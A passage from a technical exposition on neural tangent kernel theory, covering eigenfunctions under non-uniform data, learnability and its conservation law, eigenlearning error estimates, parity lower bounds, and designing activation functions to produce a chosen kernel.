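Eigenfunctions belong to a kernel and an input distribution together. Crowd the inputs into one part of the circle and the sines and cosines no longer solve the eigenfunction equation, even though the kernel is the same. The corner shows what replaces them. The second derivative of $-c|x-x'|$ is a spike of weight $-2c$ at $x=x'$, so differentiating the equation twice and neglecting the smooth part of the kernel leaves

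$$\lambda\,\phi''(x)\approx-2c\,p(x)\,\phi(x).$$

Wherever the density $p$ is constant, the solution is a wave of frequency $\sqrt{2c\,p/\lambda}$. With uniform density $1/2\pi$ this gives back $\lambda=c/(\pi k^2)$.

*Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density* (2020) derives this square-root law for densities that are constant on each of several arcs. In its example, three arcs have densities in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4. Each eigenfunction is a pure wave within each arc, and its frequencies on the three arcs are in the ratio 1 : 1.41 : 2. A wave of a given frequency takes four times as long to learn where the data are a quarter as dense, so a network stopped early can have learned fine detail in dense regions but not yet in sparse ones.

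For general regions, Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Eigenvalue Decay Rates of a Class of Neural-Network Related Kernel*, prove that the decay rate survives. For inputs in $d$-dimensional space, with a density that falls off fast enough far from the origin, the $i$-th eigenvalue of the ReLU NTK with biases is of order

$$i^{-(d+1)/d},$$

or $i^{-2}$ on an interval and $i^{-1.5}$ in the plane. (The sphere in $d+1$ dimensions has a $d$-dimensional surface, so the exponent matches the earlier one.) Their proof moves the data onto half of a sphere with the same lift to $(x,1)$ that Lai and colleagues used. The hard step is to show that restricting the kernel to part of the sphere leaves the rate unchanged. Reweighting is easier: if one density is always between $a$ and $b$ times another, each eigenvalue changes by a factor between $a$ and $b$.

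The theorem gives the rate but not the eigenfunctions or the constants. Finding those for a real dataset requires diagonalising the kernel matrix numerically, and the resulting patterns reflect the data as much as the network. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) reports that for very deep networks in the linearised regime, the kernel's leading eigenvectors align with the principal directions of the dataset. The kernel favours low frequencies only if they dominate the data. If the inputs have passed through a layer of random waves centred on some higher frequency, the kernel favours that frequency instead.

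A finite training set is unevenly distributed, and a finite network has a slightly random kernel. For a shallow ReLU network on the circle, Kalvankar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, found that these effects move any fixed set of low-frequency eigenfunctions away from sines and cosines by only order $1/\sqrt n$ in the number of samples and $1/\sqrt m$ in the width, as long as the kernel stays frozen. At small width, the kernel changes during training and the Fourier description fails. The change strengthens the kernel's lowest-frequency components and leads to a lower loss, but the eigenfunctions come no closer to sines and cosines.

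## Predicting the error from the number of samples

The kernel's eigenvalues rank the patterns a wide network can learn, but predicting how many samples each pattern needs also requires its learnability, a number that sums over all patterns to the number of samples. For a fixed number of samples, a kernel can therefore learn one pattern better only by learning others worse. Learnability and error have exact formulas when the samples are equally spaced on a circle, and can be approximated using only the eigenvalues and the target when the samples are random.

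### Learnability

Take a target function $f$ with mean square one over the input distribution. Sample it without noise at the training inputs $X$, and let $\hat f$ be the kernel interpolant. Simon and colleagues, in the eigenlearning paper, define the learnability of $f$ as the inner product

$$\mathcal L(f)=\langle f,\hat f\rangle=\mathbb E_x\big[f(x)\,\hat f(x)\big].$$

With no samples the prediction is zero, and so is the learnability. If the prediction equals the target, the learnability is one. The squared error is $\|f-\hat f\|^2=1-2\mathcal L(f)+\|\hat f\|^2$, and $\|\hat f\|^2$ is at least $\mathcal L(f)^2$ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, so

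$$\|f-\hat f\|^2\ \ge\ \big(1-\mathcal L(f)\big)^2 .$$

A low learnability guarantees a large error. The converse is looser, because $\hat f$ can contain the whole target and other patterns besides.

For an eigenfunction $\phi_i$ with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, the inner product of $\phi_i$ with $K(\cdot,x_j)$ is $\lambda_i\phi_i(x_j)$, which gives

$$\mathcal L(\phi_i)=\lambda_i\;\phi_i(X)^\top K(X,X)^{-1}\phi_i(X).$$

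The squared kernel norm of $\phi_i$ is $1/\lambda_i$, and that of its interpolant is $\phi_i(X)^\top K(X,X)^{-1}\phi_i(X)$. The learnability of an eigenfunction is therefore the fraction of its squared kernel norm that the interpolant retains. The interpolant has the smallest norm of all functions through the samples, so this fraction lies between 0 and 1. A further sample adds a constraint, which cannot make the smallest norm any smaller, so more samples never reduce an eigenfunction's learnability. (A mixture of eigenfunctions can have a learnability outside the range from 0 to 1.)

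### The total equals the number of samples

Simon and colleagues proved that, without a ridge, the learnabilities of any complete orthonormal basis of functions sum to exactly $n$, the number of training samples. They call this a conservation law because changing the kernel moves learnability from one function to another without changing the total.

The proof is easiest for a finite set of $M$ equally likely inputs. Interpolation maps the target's $M$ values linearly to $M$ predicted values, so it can be written as an $M\times M$ matrix $T$. The sum of $\langle f,Tf\rangle$ over the functions $f$ in any orthonormal basis is the trace of $T$. The diagonal entry of $T$ for an input $x$ is the weight of the target's value at $x$ in the prediction at $x$. This weight is 1 at a training input, because the interpolant returns the training value, and 0 at any other input, because the target's value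 there isn't used. The trace is therefore $n$, the number of training inputs.

For a continuous input distribution, we can instead sum the formula for $\mathcal L(\phi_i)$ over $i$. The matrices $\lambda_i\phi_i(X)\phi_i(X)^\top$ add up to $K(X,X)$, so the total is the trace of $K(X,X)^{-1}K(X,X)$, which is again $n$. Schreiber (2026) derives the same sum in *Spectral Landmarks*, where the aim is to choose a few points whose kernel functions can stand in for the whole kernel. Adding a ridge $\delta$ changes the total to the trace of $K(X,X)\,(K(X,X)+\delta I)^{-1}$, which is less than $n$.

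The smallest example has two inputs and one sample. Let the kernel be 1 on the diagonal and $k$ off it. The constant function has learnability $(1+k)/2$, and the function with values $+1$ and $-1$ has learnability $(1-k)/2$. Increasing $k$ raises the first learnability and lowers the second by the same amount.

A similar, older result is the no-free-lunch theorem for learning algorithms, by which every algorithm performs at chance level when averaged over all possible targets. Simon and colleagues note that this rarely matters in practice, because the set of all targets is so large and nearly all of them look like noise. A basis is far smaller, and on the circle it consists of waves that someone might want to learn.

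*A first-principles theory of neural network generalization* (Simon, 2021) tests the law that learnabilities sum to the number of training points, $n$, on a circle of 10 points. A rotation-invariant kernel has 10 eigenfunctions there: the constant, four pairs of sines and cosines, and the alternating pattern. Each eigenfunction was the target in turn, with the same training points every time. The networks had ReLU or tanh activations and one or four hidden layers. The ten learnabilities summed to $n$ exactly for regression with the NTK and approximately for trained wide networks. The networks deviate because the proof requires predictions to depend linearly on the training values, which fails when a network's kernel changes during training. The test used only one training run per eigenfunction, so it illustrates the law but does not measure how large the deviations typically are.

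### Equally spaced samples on a circle

Suppose $n$ samples are equally spaced on the unit circle. We write waves as $e^{ik\theta}$, where $k$ is any integer. Let $\mu_k$ be the kernel's eigenvalue at frequency $k$, with $\mu_{-k}=\mu_k$.

At the sample angles $2\pi j/n$, the waves of frequency $k$ and $k+n$ have identical values. Such waves are aliases, which *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* (2020) defines as distinct features that agree on every sampled point, possibly up to a constant multiple. Samples of frequency $k$ therefore fit any mixture of the aliases $k,\ k\pm n,\ k\pm2n,\dots$ whose coefficients $p_m$ sum to one. The interpolant is the mixture with the smallest squared kernel norm, $\sum_m p_m^2/\mu_m$. Minimising this makes each $p_m$ proportional to $\mu_m$, so

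$$\mathcal L_k=\frac{\mu_k}{\sum_{j}\mu_{k+jn}},$$

where $j$ runs over all whole numbers. The squared error is

$$(1-p_k)^2+\sum_{m\ne k}p_m^2 ,$$

the part of the target that is missing plus the aliases that the prediction contains instead. There are $n$ classes of aliases, and each class shares one unit of learnability, in agreement with the conservation law.

*Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression* (2019) has the same fraction for a finite set of waves, under the name "survival factor". If $d$ waves all have equal weight, the factor is $n/d$. A kernel without any preference between frequencies would thus learn almost nothing of each one as $d$ grows. (With noisy samples, interpolation has a further problem: *On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions* (2022) proves, on the same kind of grid, that its error need not vanish as samples are added.)

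For $n=4$ and $\mu_k=1/k^2$, the decay rate of the ReLU NTK, the aliases of frequency 1 are $1,-3,5,-7,\dots$, which include every odd number once, up to sign. Since $1+\tfrac19+\tfrac1{25}+\dots=\pi^2/8$, frequency 1 has learnability $8/\pi^2=0.81$. Frequency 3 is in the same set of aliases, and its learnability is a ninth as large, 0.09. The squares of all the coefficients sum to $\tfrac23$, so the squared error is $\tfrac53-2\mathcal L_k$. For a target with mean square one, this is 0.046 at frequency 1 and 1.49 at frequency 3.

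The table repeats the calculation with a faster decay and with eight samples.

| Eigenvalues | Samples | Learnability, frequency 1 | Error, frequency 1 | Learnability, frequency 3 | Error, frequency 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1/k^2$ | 4 | 0.811 | 0.046 | 0.090 | 1.49 |
| $1/k^2$ | 8 | 0.950 | 0.0031 | 0.615 | 0.20 |
| $1/k^4$ | 4 | 0.986 | 0.00036 | 0.012 | 1.95 |
| $1/k^4$ | 8 | 0.999 | 0.0000006 | 0.878 | 0.028 |

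For these targets, the $1/k^2$ interpolant joins the samples with straight segments, and the $1/k^4$ interpolant is a cubic spline. Choosing between them also determines how learnability is distributed across frequencies. With four samples, switching from straight segments to the spline reduces the error on frequency 1 more than a hundredfold but increases the error on frequency 3.

With eight samples the spline is better at both frequencies, because a wave of frequency below $n/2$ has only higher-frequency aliases, and a faster decay weakens them relative to the wave. A wave of frequency above $n/2$ has a lower-frequency alias, which a faster decay strengthens relative to the wave.

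The actual NTK favours frequency 1 more than the pure $1/k^2$ law does. With four samples, the previous section's one-hidden-layer NTK with biases has a learnability of 0.94 and a squared error of 0.0051 at frequency 1, and a learnability of 0.03 and a squared error of 1.82 at frequency 3.

### When samples make the prediction worse

With no samples, the kernel predicts zero everywhere and has a squared error of 1, so the errors of 1.49 and 1.95 with four samples are worse. At the four sample points, $\cos3\theta$ equals its alias $\cos\theta$, so the kernel interpolant is mostly $\cos\theta$ in both cases. Under the $1/k^2$ law, the missing part of the frequency-3 wave contributes 0.83 to the error, and the false frequency-1 wave contributes 0.66.

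The same thing happens with randomly placed samples, and for a single sample on the circle the calculation is exact. One sample at $\theta_0$ produces the prediction $f(\theta_0)K(\theta-\theta_0)/K(0)$. Here $K(0)$ is the sum of all the eigenvalues, counting the sine and cosine at each frequency separately. Averaging the squared error over $\theta_0$ gives

$$1-\frac{2\lambda_i}{\sum_j\lambda_j}+\frac{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}$$

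for an eigenfunction with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$. The error exceeds 1 whenever

$$\lambda_i<\frac{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}{2\sum_j\lambda_j}.$$

For the NTK with biases, the threshold is 0.378. The constant and frequency 1 have eigenvalues above it, and one sample reduces their expected errors to 0.513 and 0.783. Frequency 2 has an eigenvalue below it, and one sample raises its expected error to 1.147. The expected error also rises for every higher frequency.

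Simon and colleagues derive the same threshold, for kernels in general, from their estimate for random samples. They distinguish this rise from double descent, a peak in the error that appears when the number of samples approaches the effective number of parameters. Double descent requires a finite number of nonzero eigenvalues or a sharp drop in them. The early rise starts with the first sample and occurs for any set of eigenvalues if the target's eigenvalue is small enough. In their experiments on difficult eigenfunctions, both kernel regression and trained networks showed this early rise in error.

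### Randomly placed samples

Random samples have no exact aliases, but every eigenfunction still competes with all the others to explain the training values. To isolate one eigenfunction, split the kernel matrix into $\lambda_i\phi_i(X)\phi_i(X)^\top$ and a remainder $K_{-i}$. The Sherman–Morrison formula for the inverse of such a sum then gives, exactly,

$$\mathcal L(\phi_i)=\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa_i},\qquad \kappa_i=\frac1{\phi_i(X)^\top K_{-i}^{-1}\,\phi_i(X)} .$$

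$\kappa_i$ measures the strength of the competition. On the equally spaced grid, it is the sum of the aliases' eigenvalues. With $n=4$ and $\mu_k=1/k^2$, the sum is 0.23 for frequency 1 and 1.12 for frequency 3.

For random samples, Simon and colleagues argue that $\kappa_i$ varies little from one training set to another or from one eigenfunction to another. They replace all the $\kappa_i$ with a single number $\kappa$, and the conservation law determines its value. The resulting recipe has four steps:

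1. Solve $n=\sum_i\dfrac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa}$ for $\kappa$. The right-hand side falls steadily as $\kappa$ grows, so there is one positive solution and bisection finds it.
2. Compute the expected learnabilities $\mathcal L_i=\dfrac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa}$.
3. Compute the overfitting factor $\mathcal E_0=\dfrac{n}{n-\sum_i\mathcal L_i^2}$.
4. Write the target as $f=\sum_iv_i\phi_i$. The expected squared error is $\mathcal E_0\sum_i(1-\mathcal L_i)^2v_i^2$.

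A ridge $\delta$ adds $\delta/\kappa$ to the sum in step 1. Label noise of variance $\epsilon^2$ adds $\epsilon^2$ to the sum in step 4, if the test labels have the same noise.

The sum in step 4 is the error of the prediction averaged over many training sets. Predictions from individual training sets scatter around that average, and the factor $\mathcal E_0$, which is always above 1, accounts for the scatter. The factor becomes very large when the $n$ units of learnability go almost entirely to the first $n$ eigenfunctions, which Simon and colleagues describe as overconfidence that the target lies among those $n$. The factor is smaller if the kernel spreads its learnability over more eigenfunctions.

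For the NTK with biases and four random samples on the circle, the solution is $\kappa=0.212$ and the overfitting factor is 2.33. The learnabilities at frequencies 1, 2 and 3 are 0.77, 0.43 and 0.10, and the expected squared errors at these frequencies are 0.125, 0.77 and 1.91. The error at frequency 1 is about 25 times the error for equally spaced samples.

The estimate also predicts which eigenfunctions benefit most from another sample. Each new sample adds one unit of learnability, split among the eigenfunctions in proportion to $\mathcal L_i(1-\mathcal L_i)$, so those with learnability near 1/2 gain the most. In this example, a fifth sample would add about 0.14 to the learnability of each of the two waves of frequency 2, compared with 0.10 at frequency 1 and 0.05 at frequency 3.

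If one can choose where to sample, equal spacing seems to be best on the circle. Schreiber moved the sample points by gradient descent to maximise the total learnability of a Gaussian kernel's leading eigenfunctions. For kernel widths in a suitable range, every random start on the circle ended at equally spaced points. On the sphere, the method recovered the corners of the regular tetrahedron, octahedron and icosahedron.

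### The assumption behind the estimate

The conservation law is exact, but the estimate depends on an approximation. Simon and colleagues treat the values $\phi_i(x_j)$ of the eigenfunctions at the training inputs as independent draws from a standard normal distribution. This is false on the circle, where the eigenfunction $\sqrt2\cos\theta$ never exceeds 1.42 and its value determines that of $\sqrt2\cos2\theta$ at the same input. They acknowledge that nobody has a satisfactory explanation of why such a strong assumption works. They justify it on the grounds that many properties of large random matrices depend only on the mean and variance of the entries, and that the predictions agree with experiments.

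The exact results for one sample provide a check in the least favourable setting, since the argument for a common $\kappa$ is meant for large $n$:

| Target on the circle | Exact error, one sample | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.513 | 0.586 |
| Frequency 1 | 0.783 | 0.756 |
| Frequency 2 | 1.147 | 1.130 |

The estimate is 14% too high for the constant and within 4% for the other two, and it correctly predicts which errors rise above 1.

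With many samples, the estimate can be much too optimistic about an easy target. Take $\mu_k=1/k^2$ again and let $x=\pi k/n$ be small, so there are many samples per wave. The exact error for equally spaced samples is close to $\tfrac2{15}x^4$. For random samples, the recipe gives $\kappa\approx\pi^2/n^2$, an overfitting factor of 2 and an error of $2x^4$.

The true value for random samples follows from the shape of the interpolant, which is nearly straight between neighbours. The squared error of a straight segment, added up over a gap of length $h$, is proportional to $h^5$. Random gaps follow an exponential distribution, for which the average of $h^5$ is $5!=120$ times the fifth power of the average gap. The true expected error is therefore 120 times that of equal spacing, or $16x^4$, which is eight times the estimate. A few long gaps cause most of this error, and independent Gaussian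 features contain nothing like a gap. The discrepancy is hard to see on an ordinary plot because all three errors are tiny by then, but it matters to anyone who needs the estimate to be accurate in relative terms. (In one dimension, noise exposes another weakness of the assumption.)

### Tests on eigenfunctions and images

Simon and colleagues compared the estimate with NTK regression and with trained ReLU networks that had four hidden layers of width 500. The targets were eigenfunctions on a circle of 256 points, on the corners of a hypercube and on a sphere. They averaged each comparison over 30 random training sets and, for the networks, random initialisations. They also subtracted each network's initial function from its predictions to match the condition of zero initial output.

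The predicted learnabilities and squared errors agreed closely with the results of both methods over a range of sample sizes. When the group plotted learnability against the logarithm of $\lambda_i/\kappa$, the results from all three domains, with 8 and 64 samples, fell on a single S-shaped curve. This is good evidence for a common $\kappa$, since the learnabilities would otherwise scatter around the curve. Higher learning rates made training faster but worsened the agreement, as expected, because the theory assumes small steps. The predictions remained informative for much narrower networks.

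They then predicted the errors on two-class tasks from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), again with good agreement. These predictions needed far more information than those for the circle. There is no formula for the eigenfunctions of a kernel on photographs, so they computed these numerically from a kernel matrix of about 10,000 training images and used the images' labels to find the coefficients $v_i$. This takes about as much computation as fitting the 10,000 images directly, so in this form the method explains a learning curve but doesn't reduce the computation needed.

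### A target that needs exponentially many samples

Let the inputs be strings of $d$ entries, each $+1$ or $-1$, with $d$ odd, and let the target be the full parity, the product of all $d$ entries. The conservation law then leads to a lower bound on the error that holds for every fully connected architecture.

There are $2^{d-1}$ parity functions with an odd number of entries. By Yang and Salman's ordering, the full parity has the smallest eigenvalue among them. Simon and colleagues conclude from their estimate that it also has the smallest learnability. The learnabilities of all the parity functions sum to $n$, so the smallest of these $2^{d-1}$ is at most $n/2^{d-1}$. Combining this with the inequality between learnability and error gives

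$$\text{squared error}\ \ge\ \Big(1-\frac n{2^{d-1}}\Big)^2\qquad\text{for } n\le2^{d-1}.$$

We can replace the step that uses the estimate with an exact argument. We lower the eigenvalues of all the odd-sized parities to that of the full parity, and those of the even-sized parities to the smallest value among them. Lowering one function's eigenvalue never reduces the learnability of the others, so the full parity's learnability does not fall. The resulting flattened kernel $K(x,x')$ is zero unless $x'$ equals $x$ or $-x$. Every odd-sized parity has the value $+1$ or $-1$ at $x$ and the opposite value at $-x$, so the flattened kernel gives them all the same learnability, which is at most $n/2^{d-1}$. The bound therefore holds for every set of distinct training inputs, with no Gaussian assumption.

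With $d=21$, reducing the squared error to 0.25 takes at least 524,288 samples, a quarter of all possible strings. In general, an error of $\epsilon$ requires at least $2^{d-1}(1-\sqrt\epsilon)$ samples. Earlier work showed that parity is exponentially hard for Gaussian kernels. The new bound covers every rotation-invariant kernel, including the NTK of a fully connected network of any depth. Adding layers cannot help in the kernel regime because it changes the eigenvalues but not their order among the odd sizes.

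### From data statistics to a learning curve

The estimate is hard to apply to real data because it requires diagonalising a large kernel matrix. *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) replaces this step with a formula that uses the covariance matrix of the data and a decomposition of the target into polynomials.

The formula comes from Gaussian data. Rotate the inputs to their principal directions, in which the coordinates are uncorrelated, and let $\gamma_i$ be the variance in direction $i$. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation gives coordinates $z_i$ of variance one. Next, approximate the kernel by its values on a sphere whose radius is the typical length of an input. There it has an expansion in powers of the inner product,

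$$K(x,x')=\sum_{\ell\ge0}\frac{c_\ell}{\ell!}\,(x\cdot x')^\ell .$$

The approximate eigenfunctions are products of Hermite polynomials, one for each direction. These polynomials are orthonormal under the standard normal distribution, and the first three are $h_0(z)=1$, $h_1(z)=z$ and $h_2(z)=(z^2-1)/\sqrt2$. A product with degree $\alpha_i$ in direction $i$ has the approximate eigenvalue

$$\lambda_\alpha=c_{|\alpha|}\prod_i\gamma_i^{\alpha_i},\qquad |\alpha|=\sum_i\alpha_i .$$

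The single-coordinate case shows where the polynomials come from. The expansion makes the kernel an inner product of the features $1,x,x^2,\dots$, with weights that depend on $c_\ell$. If each feature varies much less than the one before it, the first eigenfunction is nearly constant and the second is nearly $x$. The third must be orthogonal to the constant, so it is $x^2$ minus its mean, which is $h_2$ after rescaling. Its eigenvalue is $c_2\gamma^2$.

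According to the formula, the spread of the data matters as much as the degree of the polynomial. For a Gaussian kernel of width $\sigma$ and data with variances $0.2\sigma^2$ and $0.05\sigma^2$ along two directions, the linear functions have eigenvalues 0.2 and 0.05 relative to the constant, and the quadratic in the wide direction has 0.04. A quadratic pattern along the wide direction is therefore almost as easy to learn as a linear one along the narrow direction.

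Karkada and colleagues proved that the formula becomes exact for Gaussian data in two limits. One is a Gaussian kernel whose width tends to infinity. The other is a kernel that depends only on $x\cdot x'$, with each coefficient $c_{\ell+1}$ at most $\epsilon c_\ell$ and $\epsilon$ tending to zero. For real data they treat the formula as a hypothesis to test, and they identify three conditions for it to work:

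- The coefficients $c_\ell$ fall fast enough with degree, relative to the largest variance.
- For kernels with a corner, such as the ReLU NTK and the Laplace kernel, the data have many effective dimensions, measured by $(\sum_i\gamma_i)^2/\sum_i\gamma_i^2$. Inputs then have nearly equal lengths, so the values on a single sphere are a good substitute for the kernel.
- The data are close enough to Gaussian.

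The formula requires data with many dimensions, so it does not apply to the NTK on a line, where the methods of the earlier sections are the right ones. It also requires the data to be nearly Gaussian. Surprisingly, this made it more accurate on complex photographs than on handwritten digits, and least accurate on tables of measurements, because the coordinates of simpler datasets look less Gaussian.

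Predicting the error also requires the target's coefficients. For perfectly Gaussian data, the average product of the labels with each polynomial would give them. On real data the polynomials overlap, and these averages count the shared part more than once. Karkada and colleagues therefore evaluate the polynomials on the sample, go through them in order of increasing degree, and subtract from each its overlap with those before it. The products of the resulting vectors with the labels give the coefficients, which can be used for every kernel. Combining them with the eigenvalues in the four-step recipe gives the learning curve.

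The predicted curves closely matched the measured ones on three image collections, CIFAR-5m, SVHN and ImageNet, for both polynomial targets and two-class versions of the real labels. For polynomial targets, the method also predicted how many samples it takes to reach a squared error of 0.5, getting both the growth rate and the constant factor right. For real labels, it still needs a large labelled sample to estimate the coefficients. Its practical advantage is that it decomposes the target once instead of doing a new matrix calculation for each kernel.

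The same eigenvalues predicted the order in which networks outside the kernel regime learn. Karkada and colleagues trained feature-learning three-layer ReLU networks, each on a single polynomial, and recorded the training time needed to reach a squared error of 0.1. That time grew as $\lambda_\alpha^{-1/2}$, whereas in the kernel regime with plentiful data it would grow as $\lambda_\alpha^{-1}$. The polynomials therefore had the same order of difficulty as in the kernel regime, but training time rose less steeply from the easier ones to the harder ones.

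## Choosing an activation function to obtain a wanted kernel

With few samples, the kernel determines most of what a wide network predicts between them. Someone who knows that the target is odd, periodic or rapidly varying would therefore like to choose a suitable kernel and then find a network that has it. For fully connected networks, this can be done exactly. Simon and colleagues proved in "Reverse Engineering the Neural Tangent Kernel" (2022) that a network with a single hidden layer can produce any kernel in a very large class, given the right activation function.

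In *Reverse engineering the NTK*, a plain-language account of that work, Simon (2022) argues that the kernel is a better starting point for design than the activation function. A plot of the kernel against the cosine between two inputs shows how far a training value's influence extends and how smooth the fit will be, neither of which can be seen in a plot of ReLU.

### The theorem and its proof

Scale all inputs to length one, and let $c$ be the cosine between two of them. Suppose the wanted kernel is

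$$K(c)=\sum_{k\ge0}a_kc^k,\qquad a_k\ge0,\quad \sum_k a_k<\infty .$$

Then $K$ is the infinite-width NTK of the bias-free network $f(x)=\frac1{\sqrt m}\sum_r v_r\,\varphi(w_r\cdot x)$ with standard normal parameters and activation

$$\varphi(z)=\sum_{k\ge0}\pm\Big(\frac{a_k}{1+k}\Big)^{1/2}h_k(z),$$

where $h_k$ are the Hermite polynomials of the previous section, and the signs are arbitrary.

For the proof, let $z=w\cdot x$ and $z'=w\cdot x'$. Both are standard normal, with correlation $c$. The Hermite polynomials satisfy

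$$e^{tz-t^2/2}=\sum_k\frac{t^k}{\sqrt{k!}}\,h_k(z).$$

Multiply this by the same series for $z'$, with $s$ in place of $t$, and average over $w$. The left-hand side becomes $e^{cst}$, whose series contains only equal powers of $s$ and $t$. Matching coefficients gives

$$\mathbb E[h_j(z)h_k(z')]=\begin{cases}c^k&\text{if }j=k,\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For an activation $\varphi=\sum_kb_kh_k$, the output weights therefore contribute $\sum_kb_k^2c^k$ to the NTK. The inner weights contribute $c\;\mathbb E[\varphi'(z)\varphi'(z')]$. By the identity used earlier for ReLU, that average is the derivative of the output average with respect to $c$, so the contribution is $\sum_kk\,b_k^2c^k$. The total is

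$$K(c)=\sum_k(1+k)\,b_k^2\,c^k ,$$

and setting $(1+k)b_k^2=a_k$ completes the proof. If gradient descent trains only the output layer, the factor $1+k$ disappears and the coefficients are $\pm\sqrt{a_k}$.

The last formula also shows that the kernel of such a network can never have a negative coefficient. On the circle, $\cos3\theta=4c^3-3c$ is a valid kernel, but no choice of $\varphi$ produces it.

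### A kernel with two terms

Take $K(c)=c+c^2$. The recipe gives $b_1=1/\sqrt2$ and $b_2=1/\sqrt3$, and since $h_1(z)=z$ and $h_2(z)=(z^2-1)/\sqrt2$,

$$\varphi(z)=\frac z{\sqrt2}+\frac{z^2-1}{\sqrt6}.$$

The output layer contributes $\tfrac12c+\tfrac13c^2$ and the hidden layer $\tfrac12c+\tfrac23c^2$.

On the circle, $c+c^2=\tfrac12+\cos\theta+\tfrac12\cos2\theta$. The constant and frequency 1 have eigenvalue $\tfrac12$, frequency 2 has $\tfrac14$, and all other frequencies have zero. The fit is therefore a combination of five functions, the constant and a sine and cosine at each of the two frequencies. Five distinct samples determine it, and a sixth generally makes an exact fit impossible. If the target is also such a combination, regression recovers it exactly from five such samples.

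Simon and colleagues give this as an example of a kernel that needs exactly one hidden layer. *Beyond ReLU* (Holzmüller and Schölpple, 2025) shows that with $h$ hidden layers, a polynomial activation of degree $m$ produces a kernel whose functions are polynomials of degree up to $m^h$. Here that degree is two, which is not a square, a cube or any higher power of a whole number, so a deeper network with the same activation in every layer cannot produce this kernel.

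### Matching the kernel to the target

An odd target calls for odd powers of $c$ only, and hence for an odd activation such as sine or tanh. The kernel then spends no learnability on even patterns. Holzmüller and Schölpple work out which patterns common activations allow in a one-hidden-layer network without biases:

| Activation | Patterns the kernel can fit |
|---|---|
| tanh | odd |
| $e^{-z^2}$ | even |
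| Sigmoid | odd, and the constant |
| ReLU, GELU | even, and linear |

GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU and common in language models, therefore has the same defect that prevented ReLU from fitting the alternating labels on the hexagon.

If the target is a periodic function of a real variable $x$ with known period $T$, the network can take $\cos(2\pi x/T)$ and $\sin(2\pi x/T)$ as inputs instead of $x$. This puts the inputs on the unit circle, as the theorem requires, and makes every prediction periodic for any activation.

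Fitting a rapidly varying function needs a kernel with more weight on high powers of $c$, which a rougher activation can provide. Holzmüller and Schölpple's results for networks with biases imply that if the $s$-th derivative of the activation is the first to jump at zero, the kernel's eigenvalues on the circle fall as $k^{-2s}$. ReLU has $s=1$. ELU, which in its standard form replaces the flat half of ReLU with $e^z-1$, has $s=2$ and so favours low frequencies much more strongly. For infinitely smooth activations, *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) describes learning high frequencies in the kernel regime as prohibitively slow.

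That describes the far end of the spectrum, though, and a smooth activation can still treat the first several frequencies almost equally. For $\varphi(z)=\sin(\omega z)$ the averages have closed forms, and the NTK is

$$K(c)=e^{-\omega^2}\big[\sinh(\omega^2c)+\omega^2c\cosh(\omega^2c)\big].$$

With $\omega=6$, the eigenvalues at frequencies 3 and 5 are 90% and 72% of the eigenvalue at frequency 1. For the one-hidden-layer ReLU network with biases, they are 3% and 1%.

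No activation can make frequency 3 easier to learn than frequency 1. Expanding $\cos^k\theta$ into waves gives binomial coefficients, which shrink as the frequency rises through the odd numbers when $k$ is odd, or through the even numbers when $k$ is even. The kernel is a sum of such powers with non-negative weights, so its coefficients follow the same order. To favour frequency 3 over frequency 1, one has to change the inputs, for example to $\cos3\theta$ and $\sin3\theta$.

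### One hidden layer in place of four

The NTK of a deep ReLU network without biases also has a power series with non-negative coefficients, so by the theorem some activation gives a network with one hidden layer the same kernel. Simon and colleagues built such an activation to match the kernel of a ReLU network with four hidden layers and tested it on 800 samples of wine data. They trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer, a ReLU network with four, and a network with one hidden layer and the new activation.

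The two ReLU networks behaved very differently. The imitation matched the four-layer network's loss and accuracy almost exactly on both training and test data. The match lasted throughout training because the kernel-regime prediction $f_t$ depends on the network only through $K$ at every time $t$.

Simon concludes that "depth doesn't buy us anything" in fully connected networks for someone who knows what they are doing, and adds that convolutional networks are probably different. The experiment supports this for networks close to the kernel regime. It does not show what depth contributes when internal representations change during training.

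### Why the activation is not a polynomial in practice

Simon and colleagues adjusted non-polynomial activation functions to approximate the wanted kernel. They gave up the obvious way to use the theorem, cutting the Hermite series off after a few terms, because networks with polynomial activations tended to diverge during training.

Polynomial activations can have very large values and slopes when the input is unusually large. At $z=4$, ReLU has value 4 and slope 1, while $h_5$ has value 41 and slope 74. A standard normal input exceeds 4 in absolute value about once in 16,000 draws. A layer of 1,000 neurons processing 800 samples computes 800,000 such inputs to the activation, so about 50 are that large, and they can dominate a gradient step.

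Polynomials also need far more neurons before the kernel settles. The output layer's part of $K(x,x)$ is an average of $\varphi(z)^2$ over neurons, and its relative scatter depends on the fourth moment of $\varphi(z)$. Reducing the scatter to 10% takes 200 neurons for $h_1$, 1,400 for $h_2$ and about 465,000 for $h_5$, but only 50 for $\sin(6z)$, which is bounded.

More recently, *Polynomial, trigonometric, and tropical activations* (Khalfaoui-Hassani and Kesselheim, 2025) showed that polynomial activations can train at scale. It trained the language model GPT-2 and the image classifier ConvNeXt with Hermite activations, without clamping or any other extra mechanism. The initialisation keeps the variance of the signal constant from layer to layer, and the coefficients are trainable. The initial coefficient of $h_k$ is $1/\sqrt{k!}$ for every $k\ge1$. In a one-hidden-layer network this corresponds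 to $a_k=(1+k)/k!$, which gives a very smooth kernel. The paper also found that weights that fall more slowly, as a power law, reached similar losses but were less stable at high degree. The deep ReLU kernel needs slowly falling weights of this kind.

### Parity on eleven bits

In their parity experiment, Simon and colleagues used a target whose structure is fully known. The inputs are the 2,048 strings of eleven entries, each $\pm1$, and the target is the product of a string's entries. They trained on half of the strings and tested on the rest.

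| Network or kernel | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| ReLU | 29% |
| $10\sin(6z)$ | 82% |
| $\tfrac12\sin(6z)$ | 100% |
| Ideal odd kernel (expected) | 75% |

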